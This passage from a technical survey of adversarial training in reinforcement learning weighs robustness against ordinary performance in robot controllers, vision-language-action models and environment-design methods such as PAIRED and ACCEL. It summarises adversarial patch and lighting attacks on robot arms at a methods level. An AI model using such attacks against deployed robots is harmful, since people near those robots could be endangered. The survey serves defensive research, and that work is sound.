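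For the carrier robot, the data allow only a best-case estimate for adversarial training, because the team didn't run the seven scenarios under attack. The best case assumes that every attack makes the standard steering network fail and that attacks never affect the level 1 network. The level 1 network then completes two fewer scenarios than the standard network without attacks and five more under attack, so it breaks even when attacks occur in 29 percent of runs. The level 3 network can never break even, because it completes no scenarios with or without attacks.

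These figures give every failure equal weight. If the standard robot crashes into a person when attacked, and the designer considers this ten times as bad as failing to get through a hallway, the break-even point for level 1 falls from 29 percent to about 3 percent. The designer's choice may also affect how often attacks happen, since people have more reason to attack a robot they know is undefended.

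### Robots that follow written instructions

Newer studies report success rates with and without attack for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Like the carrier robot's controllers, these models learn largely from demonstrations. They are also easy to attack. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed pattern placed in view of a physical arm cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a widely studied model, from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another.

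*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack and a defence. The attack covers about 5 percent of the camera image with a patch that distorts the output of the visual encoder, the part of the model that turns images into numbers the rest of the model can use. The defence retrains only the encoder, with two equally weighted goals. The first is to keep its output for a clean image close to the original encoder's output. The second is to bring its output for the same image with a patch close to what the original encoder produced without the patch. The first goal protects ordinary performance, much as PPO's ordinary loss does in BARPO.

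*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a patch that draws the model's attention away from the object it should handle. The paper's defence, SARF, trains the encoder so that the model keeps attending to the places the original model attends to in a clean image. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the change that adversarial training makes to the encoder on some tasks and adds it to a model for other tasks, which avoids repeating the training.

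All three studies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. The arrows in the table point from the undefended model to the defended one, and the last column applies the break-even formula to success rates.

| Model and tasks | Defence and attack | Success, no attack | Success, attacked | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, all suites | Xu and colleagues' defence, their own patch | 74.7% → 73.3% | 0% → 34.2% | 4% |
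| OpenVLA, all suites | SARF, attention patch | 76.8% → 76.6% | 0% → 71.4% | Under 1% |
| OpenVLA, Goal suite | Xu and colleagues' defence, their own patch | 79.2% → 77.2% | 0% → 60.4% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, Goal suite | Xu and colleagues' defence, attention patch | 79.2% → 77.2% | 0% → 2.8% | 42% |
| π₀, Long suite | Transferred defence, Xu and colleagues' patch | 81.0% → 75.8% | 32.8% → 71.4% | 12% |

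In most of these cases the defence is a net gain even if attacks are fairly rare. The main exception is the fourth row, where the attacker used a kind of patch that the defence had not trained on. The loss without an attack was the same as in the third row, but the gain almost disappeared. So a break-even figure applies only to the attack used to calculate it, and attackers will look for one that the defence doesn't cover. SARF did better here. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues optimised the attention patch again to defeat the defended model, they still measured a success rate of 71.4 percent.

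The small losses are hard to measure precisely. Xu and colleagues found that the undefended OpenVLA failed 26.9 percent of the Goal tasks, compared with 20.8 percent in the SARF study. Both studies give the same failure rates without an attack for the model with Xu and colleagues' defence. Using the SARF study's baselines for all four suites raises the defence's average loss from 1.5 to 3.6 points.

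These results weaken the claim that robots trained on demonstrations must lose a lot of ordinary performance. The defences had two advantages that Lechner and colleagues lacked. They started from models trained on far more data, and they kept the encoder close to its original behaviour. They also protect against a visible patch on a small part of the image instead of slight changes to every pixel.

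The evidence from physical arms is incomplete. In the SARF study, the undefended model succeeded in 72 percent of trials without a patch and 23 percent with one, and the defended model succeeded in 65 percent with the patch. The team didn't test the defended arm without a patch. If it does at least as well without one, the defence lowers success by at most 7 points when there is no patch and raises it by 42 when there is, so it breaks even at an attack frequency of 14 percent or less. For the transferred defence, the average success rates in the same three conditions were 68, 20.3 and 45.8 percent. The same calculation then gives an upper limit of 47 percent, which is too high to settle the question.

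Ordinary disturbances are probably much more common than attacks. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), undefended models succeeded in 79 to 97 percent of trials in normal conditions but in only 40 to 63 percent under a mixture of disturbances such as delayed movements and distracting objects. Robust training can help with some disturbances. *RobustVLA* (2025) raised the success rate of the model π₀ from 51 to 94 percent under one type of random noise, but only from 31 to 36 percent under another.

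Adversarial training can also create new weaknesses, as Korkmaz found in video games. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked vision-language-action models with a spotlight and cut their success rate to zero. They report that making these models robust to changes in lighting can leave them blind to colour. A robot arm with that weakness could fail when asked to pick up the red cup instead of the blue one.

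## How the cost changes with the strength of the adversary

Most of the studies described so far set the adversary's strength in advance. With a very weak adversary, episodes look nearly the same as in ordinary training, so the policy learns nearly the same behaviour. If the adversary is very strong, all actions lead to equally bad returns, and the policy can't learn which ones are better. In their survey, Schott and colleagues call the size of the perturbation one of the most challenging things to adjust in adversarial training.

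A strong adversary can make a task impossible, so that no policy earns any reward. It can also leave the task possible but keep a policy from learning the solution. In a third case, the policy may learn the solution easily but earn much less with it when nobody attacks, as with the detour at the river. Better training helps only in the second case, where a good solution exists but the policy hasn't found it.

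### Natural return at different budgets

With exact planning, natural return falls in steps as the adversary's budget grows. In the river example, it drops suddenly when the robust policy switches to the detour. In a task with many such choices, the policy switches at a different budget for each one, so the steps can look like a smooth decline.

In Lechner and colleagues' gesture network, raising the adversary's budget from one colour step to two lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs almost four times as much as raising it from zero to one.

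Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, looked for the same pattern in simulated robots. They used Tessler and colleagues' noisy design, which gives the adversary a share of every command. They trained the robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards a policy for both varied actions and high return. When the adversary controlled 1 percent of each command, the robots performed about as well as after ordinary training. At 20 percent, performance fell sharply on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Between these levels, it generally declined as the adversary's share grew, though not with every increase.

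However, Liu and colleagues define "average performance" as performance under the adversarial perturbation, so these results don't measure natural return. The drop at 20 percent may mean that the policy got worse, but an adversary interfering with a fifth of every command during the test could also lower the score without any loss of natural return.

The policies trained at 20 percent held up better on most robots when the team changed the robots' mass. But this was measured relative to each policy's own performance at normal mass, which favours policies that start from a low score.

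The uneven decline could be chance, but exact planning can also produce one. Suppose route A returns 10 in calm conditions and 4 under a disturbance of any strength. Route B returns 6 until the disturbance is strong enough to block it, and then 0. The robust policy takes A when the adversary's budget is zero, B at moderate budgets and A again at large ones, so its natural return goes from 10 to 6 and back to 10.

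### Over-caution and failure to learn

Excessive caution can lower reward even when no adversary interferes with training. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from a network trained in ordinary conditions and adds caution only when the agent acts. At each decision, the agent considers every possible true state within a chosen distance of the observation and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. The network is the same at every distance, so any difference in reward comes only from the caution.

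Under attack, the average reward was highest when the chosen distance was close to the attacker's real budget. At much larger distances, the reward fell steeply, whatever the strength of the attack or noise. Against random noise, the best distance was smaller than the noise, because random errors are rarely as harmful as deliberate ones.

Lutter, Belousov and colleagues found in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021) that a strong adversary can also prevent learning. Their policies had to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it. The pendulum was either a plain one, one on a moving cart (a cartpole) or one on a rotating arm (a Furuta pendulum). The reward penalized distance from the upright position and motor effort, so the best possible score was close to zero.

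Their method, robust fitted value iteration, assumes that the physics is known and trains a network V to estimate the value of each state. The policy acts to move the state in the direction in which V rises fastest, written ∇V. The strongest push of size ε goes the opposite way:

push = −ε · ∇V / ‖∇V‖

The adversary also perturbs the motor commands, the observations and the physical parameters. The table compares this method with and without an adversary during training, when nobody attacks during testing.

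| System | Reward without adversarial training | Reward with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum | −30.5 | −32.7 |
| Simulated cartpole | −24.2 | −27.1 |
| Simulated Furuta pendulum | −27.7 | −41.3 |
| Physical cartpole | −143.7 | −74.1 |
| Physical Furuta pendulum | −82.1 | −278.0 |

In simulation, adversarial training made the penalty 7, 12 and 49 percent larger. On the physical cartpole it roughly halved the penalty, because the standard policy failed in 27 percent of attempts and the robust one never did. On the physical Furuta pendulum both policies always succeeded, but the robust one had more than three times the penalty. The robust policy tends to switch abruptly between full force in opposite directions, and small delays in the control loop made the pendulum shake while balancing.

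Lutter and colleagues varied the adversary's strength with two ways of collecting training data. When they sampled evenly from all possible states, a stronger adversary slightly lowered the reward and slowed learning, but the policy completed the task at every strength. When they used only states that the policy had visited, strong adversaries prevented it from learning the cartpole and Furuta tasks. On the Furuta pendulum, the reward never rose. The policy often did nothing, because motor effort reduces the reward and it had not found a way to get the pendulum upright.

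Policies trained on the full range of states solved these tasks against the same adversary, so the tasks were still possible. The other policies failed because they never came across the solution. This is a serious problem for robots with many joints, which have far too many possible states to sample evenly, so training has to rely on the states the policy visits.

### Changing the budget during training

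A schedule starts with a small attack budget and raises it, so the policy can learn to earn reward before it faces the full adversary. SA-PPO and BARPO both use one, and *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses one for drones that must avoid each other. Andam and colleagues added a schedule when they rewrote SA-ATLA, which originally had none, and they consider it important for getting the policy to converge. They applied it only to the policy's training and trained the attacking network at the full budget throughout.

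Raising the adversary's budget gradually during training can make much larger budgets usable. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* raises the budget in phases and skips ahead when it can. Each phase starts from the best policies from several runs of the previous phase. In the video game Pong, the resulting policies were robust to changes of up to 25/255 of each pixel's range, compared with 5/255 for the best earlier method. Some of the improvement may come from picking the best of several runs, which takes more computing time.

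A schedule that ignores the policy's performance can still lower natural return. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) trained simulated legged robots on recorded data without perturbations, then continued training while an adversary distorted the motor commands. Their schedules changed how often the adversary interfered, not how strongly. Raising the frequency at a steady rate lowered performance in normal conditions, and tying it to a running average of the policy's performance reduced that loss. They computed the distortions once, against the policy from before the continued training, so the adversary didn't adapt as the policy improved.

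Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, set the pace by how much worst-case return the policy would lose if the budget rose slightly. They call this the marginal cost of robustness. In their method, ε limits how far the adversary can move the next-state probabilities from the simulator's, measured by KL divergence. If m is the marginal cost, w the weight on reaching the target budget and k the step size, the update is

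new ε = ε + k · [ 2w(ε_target − ε) − m ]

The first term in the brackets raises the budget towards the target, and the second opposes that increase while more robustness reduces performance. The budget stops rising when the two terms are equal. With a target of 1, w at 1 and m at 0.5, it stops at 0.75. The budget reaches the target only if more robustness no longer reduces performance, so a designer who needs protection at the target would have to set w high or finish training at that budget.

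Satheesh and colleagues report returns 24.1 percent higher on average than those from ordinary training and from fixed or simpler schedules. That figure covers a range of perturbed conditions, so it doesn't measure the effect on natural return.

The adaptive method of Liu and colleagues can lower the adversary's strength as well as raise it. The adversary's share of control, ε, starts at 0.1. Training then repeats these steps:

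1. Measure the distance between the policy's action and the adversary's.
2. Compare it with a running average of earlier distances.
3. Raise ε if the new distance is below the average, and lower it if it is above.
4. Update the average, giving a weight of β to the old value and 1 − β to the new distance.

The direction in step 3 follows the paper's formula, but the paper's explanation describes the opposite, weakening the attack when the two actions are close. Either way, the distance between the actions is only a rough guide to harm, because a very different action can be harmless and a slightly different one can make a robot fall.

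During training, the adaptive method performed about as well as ordinary SAC on most tasks, while a fixed adversary lowered performance. In tests on 121 combinations of mass and friction for each of four robots (Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid), the adaptive method did better overall than both alternatives on every robot, with the clearest gains on Hopper and Walker.

On Hopper, the method's return was 3,043 with β at 0.5 and no attack, and 2,621 when an attacker falsified the observations. The paper gives no matching figures for ordinary SAC, so the loss in return without an attack is unknown.

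Another row of the same results raises doubts about how much the adversary contributed. With β at 1, the running average stays at its starting value of zero. By the printed formulas, every distance then counts as too large, and ε shrinks towards zero. Yet this version scored 2,972 without an attack and 2,566 with one, within 3 percent of the best setting. If the code follows the formulas, a policy trained with almost no adversary was about as robust to false observations as one trained with the full method.

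### Attacks that preserve part of the reward

A schedule changes the budget over time but doesn't distinguish between safe and dangerous states. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott and colleagues, January 2026) varies the attack's strength from state to state, so it can be severe on open ground and mild on a narrow bridge.

For an action a in state s, let N be the best return attainable with no attack, and W the best return attainable against the strongest attack in the uncertainty set. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy that has fully adapted to it can still earn at least

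F = W + α(N − W)

If N is 100, W is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave the best attainable return at 68 points or higher. The adversary has no extra limit when α is 0, and it can't lower the best attainable return when α is 1.

This rule also determines when the agent should give up a rewarding but risky action. Suppose action a is better than action b without an attack, so N_a > N_b, and the adversary pushes both down to their floors. The agent then prefers b if

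(1 − α)W_b + αN_b > (1 − α)W_a + αN_a

Moving the W terms to one side and the N terms to the other, and dividing by 1 − α, gives

W_b − W_a > [α/(1 − α)] · (N_a − N_b)

The agent switches when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in natural return. At the river, the detour gains 5 points in the worst case and loses 4 in calm conditions, so the agent takes it if α/(1 − α) is below 5/4, which means α is below 5/9. The threshold is the same for λ, the weight on natural return in Xu and Mannor's weighted sum, so α and λ have the same effect in this single decision.

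In longer tasks, the adversary can't always push an action exactly to its floor. Let e_a and e_b be the amounts by which the two actions end up above their floors. The full condition then has a correction term, δ:

W_b − W_a > [α/(1 − α)] · (N_a − N_b) − δ, where δ = (e_b − e_a)/(1 − α)

The paper's printed condition for taking the detour has +δ, but the algebra in its proof gives −δ, and the river example confirms the minus sign. With α at 0.5, the floors are 1.5 for the bridge and 2 for the detour. If the adversary can only get the bridge down to 2.1, the agent should stay on the bridge. In that case δ is −0.6/0.5 = −1.2, so the corrected condition requires 5 to exceed 4 + 1.2. It doesn't, so the agent stays on the bridge. The printed condition would wrongly send the agent to the detour, because it only requires 5 to exceed 2.8.

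If the uncertainty set is so large that the strongest attack destroys all reward everywhere, W is the same for every action, so no action has a worst-case advantage. Schott and colleagues prove that the best policy under a reward-preserving attack is then also the best policy without one, so robustness costs no natural return. The policy can still learn to recover from disturbances, but it has no reason to choose a safer route. To give it one, the designer needs an uncertainty set in which some routes are clearly safer than others.

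The paper demonstrates the method on a grid where an agent has to walk from the bottom-left corner to a goal in the top-left corner. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and stepping on a black square loses the agent 1 point and ends the episode. The adversary can alter where each move leads. Under ordinary robust planning, the agent avoids the path to the goal altogether, because the adversary might push it onto a black square.

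For every state and action, the reward-preserving version first computes N by planning without an adversary and W by planning against the strongest one. It then plans again, limiting the adversary's strength separately for each state and action and lowering the limit wherever the value falls below its floor. With α at 0.3, the agent reaches the goal. The example shows that local limits can let an agent complete a task it failed under a uniform limit, but it covers only one map with a deliberately large uncertainty set.

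A simulated robot has too many states for exact planning, so neural networks called critics estimate the returns instead. Nobody knows what a fully adapted policy would earn, so the method uses what a slightly older copy of the current policy would earn. This makes the guarantee approximate. For attacks on observations, training works as follows:

1. Find the direction in which changing the observation leads to the action with the lowest estimated return.
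2. Estimate the return with no attack and with an attack at the full budget, and compute the floor F from these two values.
3. Try 40 attack sizes, from the full budget down to almost nothing, and find the largest that keeps the estimated return above the floor.
4. Draw the actual size at random, so that it stays below this limit 99 percent of the time.
5. Apply the attack, then update the policy and the critics with the new experience.

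The draws in step 4 follow an exponential distribution, so most attacks are much weaker than the limit. The average attack size is about 22 percent of the limit.

Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah by training a policy with SAC for 20 million steps without an adversary, then another 30 million with one. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good results across the whole range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best.

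Policies trained at one fixed attack strength did well when tested at that strength but much worse when the attack was considerably weaker or stronger. Similarly, the Lunar Lander policies did better under attack than without it. Such a policy can lose natural return because it has adapted to constant interference, even if it isn't especially cautious.

Training with attack strengths drawn uniformly from a range made policies robust to more conditions, but the policy with α at 0.6 earned more reward at every strength tested, including zero. With two other kinds of attack, some fixed or random settings did slightly better at particular strengths but worse with no attack or under stronger attacks.

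The evidence comes from one robot with three training runs per setting. The team also tuned three settings for its own method and fewer for the alternatives. The tests did not include attacks by a network trained to defeat a particular policy, which often exposed weaknesses in Andam and colleagues' study.

### What each limit leaves unprotected

The river example shows what a designer gives up by limiting the adversary in training. Suppose a real attacker can push the agent off the bridge with probability 0.5.

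| Adversary in training | Route learned | Natural return | Return against the real attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget (0.5) | Detour | 2 | 2 |
| Smaller budget (0.2) | Bridge | 6 | −3 |
| Schedule rising to 0.5 | Detour | 2 | 2 |
| Reward-preserving, α = 0.6 | Bridge | 6 | −3 |
| Reward-preserving, α = 0.5 | Detour | 2 | 2 |

The simplest way to limit the adversary is to give it a smaller budget, but training then protects the policy only against attacks within that budget. The policy may withstand somewhat stronger attacks, but it isn't trained to. This is acceptable if the designer has good evidence of what an attacker can do. Without such evidence, the designer is preserving natural return by assuming that the attacker is weak.

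A schedule that reaches the full budget and stays there long enough keeps all the worst-case protection, because the final objective is the same. It can recover reward that the policy lost because it failed to learn, as on the Furuta pendulum, but not the 4 points lost by taking the detour. The protection shrinks if the schedule stops early, as Satheesh and colleagues' rule allows.

With a state-dependent limit, the policy trains against strong attacks in most places but weak ones where a strong attack would do the most damage. A real attacker has no reason to follow that pattern and would do best to strike on the bridge. If the bridge is the only way across, the designer loses little, because no policy could withstand the full attack there. If there is a detour, α determines whether the agent takes it, and a high α leaves it exposed at the most dangerous point.

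BARPO keeps the full ε everywhere but gives the adversary a different goal to reduce the damage, so it too trains against attacks weaker than the worst possible. For physical robots, Lutter and colleagues suggest setting the adversary's limit from data, by alternating between training in simulation and testing on the real machine until the policy can do the task without being too cautious. That would fit the limit to natural disturbances rather than to a deliberate attacker.

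## Training on adversarially chosen environments and mazes

An adversary can build the task itself instead of interfering with a fixed one, for example by choosing where a maze has walls, how a race track bends or how rough the ground is. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this kind of training unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designer lists the features that may vary, and an algorithm chooses their values throughout training.

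The reward a policy gives up for robustness is harder to define here, because a policy meant for many mazes has no single normal maze in which to measure its natural return. Most studies compare the adversarially trained policy with one trained on random environments and report the average result on environments that neither policy trained on.

### Choosing between three mazes

Most of these studies use the same maze task, in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. The agent earns a reward of 1 − T/250 if it reaches the goal in T steps, and nothing if it hasn't arrived after 250 steps. Suppose the adversary can choose among three mazes. The shortest route takes 25 steps in maze A and 100 in maze B, and maze C has no route because walls surround the goal.

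| Maze | Best attainable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return picks maze C, where every action earns nothing, so the agent learns nothing. Random selection spends a third of the training on each maze. An adversary that maximises regret picks maze B, which is hard for the agent but solvable. If the agent's return in B then rises to 0.58, its regret falls to 0.02, and the adversary switches to maze A.

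An adversary that maximizes regret also tends to choose easier mazes first. If the agent failed in both A and B, its regret would be 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, so the adversary would start with A. Dennis and colleagues point out that this gives the agent a curriculum in which the mazes get harder as it improves.

Minimising the largest regret also produces less cautious policies than maximising the worst-case return. At the river, the bridge returns 6 in calm conditions and −3 under attack, while the detour always returns 2. The bridge's regret is therefore 0 in calm conditions and 5 under attack, and the detour's is 4 and 0. An agent that can't tell which conditions it faces minimises its largest regret by taking the bridge with probability 4/9, which limits its regret to about 2.2. Compared with always taking the detour, this raises its natural return from 2 to 3.8 but lowers its worst-case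 return from 2 to −0.2.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising the largest regret finds such a policy. The proof requires the gap between success and failure to be larger than the differences among successes or among failures. The maze reward doesn't meet this condition, because a very slow success earns almost as little as a failure. Suppose one policy solves every maze but loses 0.5 in an easy one by being slow, and another is fast but fails in a maze whose best return is 0.4. Minimising the largest regret favours the second policy, because its largest regret is 0.4 and the first policy's is 0.5.

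### PAIRED

Nobody knows the best attainable return in a newly built maze, so the algorithm has to estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues did this with a second agent. They call the agent they want to train the protagonist and the second one the antagonist, and the method PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. Training repeats these steps:

1. The adversary, a third network, places the agent, the goal and then the wall blocks, one at a time.
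2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If the antagonist's best attempt in maze B earns 0.5 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.3, although the true regret is 0.4. In maze C both agents earn 0, so the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing by building it.

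The team tested the agents on mazes designed by people. In a spiral labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against a return-minimising adversary and zero for agents trained on random mazes. In a maze full of dead ends, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18 percent of trials, and the other two groups never reached it.

A second comparison of the two adversaries used Hopper, where each adversary added torques to the robot's joints. The adversary's strength rose from a tenth of the robot's own to equal it over 300 iterations. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary left the task solvable, and the robot trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction. The experiment compared only the two adversaries, so it doesn't show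 how either robot would have performed relative to one with ordinary training.

The maze results depend heavily on how the random mazes are generated. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the random mazes in the original comparison with PAIRED had at most 25 blocks. When they allowed 50 blocks for both methods, agents trained on random mazes did better than PAIRED agents and, after about 500 million steps, could solve almost all the test mazes. So a designer can sometimes get the same benefit without an adversary by making random environments more complex.

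### Replaying the most useful random environments

Jiang and colleagues kept the random generator and used regret only to choose among the environments it produced. Their method builds on prioritised level replay (PLR), where a level is one specific environment, such as a single maze. The improved version, robust PLR, works as follows:

1. About half the time, generate a random level and run the agent in it without updating the policy.
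2. Estimate the agent's regret there, and store the level if the estimate is high enough.
3. The rest of the time, pick a stored level, favouring those with high estimates and those not replayed for a while.
4. Train the agent on that level and update the estimate.

For each maze, the estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there minus the return its value network predicts. If the agent once earned 0.6 in maze B and the network predicts 0.2, the estimate is 0.4. But if the agent has never reached the goal, its highest return is 0 and the estimate is about 0, the same as for the unsolvable maze C. The method can therefore miss a maze that is solvable but too hard for the agent to solve even by luck.

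For a driving task, the team used another estimate, the positive value loss, which averages how far the results exceeded the network's predictions and counts any shortfall as zero. This estimate depends on what the current policy achieves, which may be far from the best attainable return.

The original PLR also trained on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues proved that this can move the policy away from the lowest possible worst-case regret. If a share p of the training uses levels chosen for high regret, and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the excess regret is at most

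2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

With maze returns between 0 and 1 and p at 0.5, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. If the agent trains only on the chosen levels, the limit is zero. The guarantee assumes that neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, and the proof doesn't show that training reaches that point.

The table gives average returns on eight test mazes and on copies of 20 Formula 1 tracks. Training for the mazes used at most 25 blocks. On the tracks, a full lap earns 1,000 points minus 0.1 per step.

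| Training environments | Test mazes | Formula 1 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 | 341 |
| Return-minimising adversary | 0.0 | – |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| Original PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR did best on both tasks, although it updated its policy only half as often as the original version. Training it for twice as long in the mazes, so that it made as many updates as the original, raised its average to 0.7.

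PAIRED failed badly on the tracks because its adversary exploited the difference between the two agents. The adversary built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist got worse until it could no longer drive properly even on the original, easier tracks. This clear loss of ordinary performance came from the way PAIRED estimated and pursued regret, since robust PLR also selects for regret and did better than random training.

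### Editing environments with ACCEL

Random search becomes less effective as the number of possible environments grows, because few of them are both hard and solvable. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore make small changes to levels that have already proved useful. Their method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), uses the positive value loss in all its tasks. In the mazes, it starts from empty rooms and repeats these steps:

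1. Pick a stored maze with high estimated regret and train the agent on it.
2. Add or remove a few blocks, or move the goal.
3. Run the agent in the edited maze without training, and estimate its regret.
4. Store the edited maze if the estimate is high enough.

Making small edits to useful mazes works if similar mazes have similar regret, because each edit is then likely to produce another useful maze. After dozens of edits, an empty room can become a complicated maze.

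The team also trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk over terrain with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. The next table gives average success in 12 test mazes, and the robot's return on easy terrain and on hard terrain that combines these obstacles.

| Training environments | Test mazes | Easy terrain | Hard terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-minimising adversary | 5% | 154 | −44 |
| PAIRED | 39% | 207 | −47 |
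| Random | 62% | 262 | 24 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 304 | 83 |
| ACCEL | 90% | 318 | 236 |

ACCEL agents succeeded in 53 percent of trials in mazes of 51 by 51 squares, though they had trained only on mazes of 15 by 15. Robust PLR reached 25 percent, and the other methods failed. At 101 by 101 squares, even ACCEL succeeded in only 8 percent of trials.

The team had already used three of the 12 test mazes to choose the training settings. Without those three, the averages are 91 percent for ACCEL, 72 for robust PLR, 63 for random mazes and 39 for PAIRED, so the tuning doesn't explain the ranking. The results for PAIRED and the return-minimising adversary come from the study by Jiang and colleagues. Their mazes apparently had at most 25 blocks, while the random mazes had up to 60. That difference may explain some of the advantage of random mazes over PAIRED.

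The walking results also depend on the terrain ACCEL starts from. When it started from random terrain instead of easy terrain, its return on hard terrain fell from 236 to 163. That is still about twice robust PLR's return, but the easy start contributed a large part of the gain. In the mazes, starting from random layouts barely changed the success rate, which was 88 percent instead of 90.

Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest the weaker methods did badly because much of the possible terrain is useless for learning. The robot loses 100 points when it falls, so on ground it can't cross, it may learn to avoid falling instead of trying to walk. For a similar reason, some of the pendulum policies did nothing.

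### Ordinary performance and specialists

For the walking robot, easy terrain is the closest test to ordinary conditions. On that terrain, ACCEL's return was 21 percent higher than random training's, while the return-minimising adversary's was 41 percent lower. In a smaller task, where an agent had to cross a grid without touching lava, ACCEL had a perfect score in rooms with no lava. Random training scored between 0.81 and 0.89 in those rooms, and the return-minimising adversary scored 0.76. ACCEL had an advantage in this test because it starts from empty rooms.

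It would be fairer to compare the robust policy with one trained only for the environment in which both are tested. Parker-Holder and colleagues did this for the hard terrain. A policy with the same network and algorithm, trained only there, scored 239. ACCEL's policy, which could also handle many other kinds of terrain, scored 236, with a standard error of about 9, so it lost almost no measurable reward. However, ACCEL trained for about twice as many simulated steps, and the specialized policy might have improved with a longer run. Neither policy reached 300, the score that counts as solving this terrain.

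ACCEL compares less favourably with POET, an earlier method that evolves pairs of terrains and robots, training a separate specialist for each terrain. On six extremely difficult terrains that POET's specialists had solved, ACCEL's average success ranged from 0 to 12 percent. The test was harder for ACCEL, because each specialist had to solve only one fixed version of its terrain, whereas ACCEL faced a new version with the same settings in every trial. Even so, the result is consistent with generality reducing performance on the hardest tasks.

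### When the largest regret can't fall

Choosing environments by regret works less well if the agent can't see what it needs to know. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the goal is at the left or right end, and the agent can't tell which. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. The best policy for either version earns 1, but an agent that doesn't know the version can only guess, so it averages 0. Its regret is therefore 1, and further training can't lower it.

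Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which return 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, where regret is 1. Because the objective counts only the largest regret, an agent that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none score the same. Training can stop improving the agent even though it still has a lot to learn in the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

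The estimate used for the mazes in robust PLR has the same problem. A lucky guess in a T-maze sets the highest return to 1 while the predicted return stays near 0, so the estimated regret remains close to 1. A milder version can occur in the standard maze task, where an agent that needs 50 steps to discover a dead end earns 0.2 less than a policy that already knows the route. Mazes with long dead ends can therefore have high regret even if the agent explores as well as possible.

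The proposed remedy, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), repeats the training on fewer and fewer levels:

1. Train the agent and the adversary until the largest regret can't fall any further.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation it can encounter in the levels the adversary now chooses.
3. Remove those levels from the adversary's choices.
4. Train again on the remaining levels, changing the agent's behaviour only in situations that step 2 didn't fix.
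5. Repeat until no levels remain.

In the example, the agent keeps guessing in T-mazes and then learns to solve the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues proved that each round does not change regret in the removed levels and never raises the largest regret among the remaining levels. Abate and colleagues' best-effort policies break ties similarly.

The agent can still lose some reward. If an ordinary maze looks exactly like a T-maze for the first few steps, the agent has to begin the way it learned for T-mazes, even if another start would be better. Working through every possible level is also impractical, so a real training run has to stop early. In tests with a lot of unavoidable regret, ReMiDi performed significantly better than standard regret-based training.

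### Changing the starting state of a kitchen

An adversary can also make small changes to a familiar environment before an episode begins. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Each policy controlled both cooks. The adversary could make up to three changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. These changes could occur in normal play and rarely blocked the cooks' way, but they often made the policies fail.

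Ordinary adversarial training struggles here because the policy earns almost no reward in the altered kitchens, too little to learn from. The team's defence, boosted adversarial training, has two stages. The first trains the policy to imitate its original behaviour, closely in the normal kitchen and more loosely in altered ones, so that it can still earn some reward. The second trains it with reinforcement learning on a mixture of the normal kitchen, randomly altered kitchens and kitchens altered by the adversary.

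The study reports game scores instead of success rates. The table gives averages over the study's six kitchen layouts. The policies in the first row had extra training in the normal kitchen so that they trained as long as the boosted policies.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Adversary's changes |
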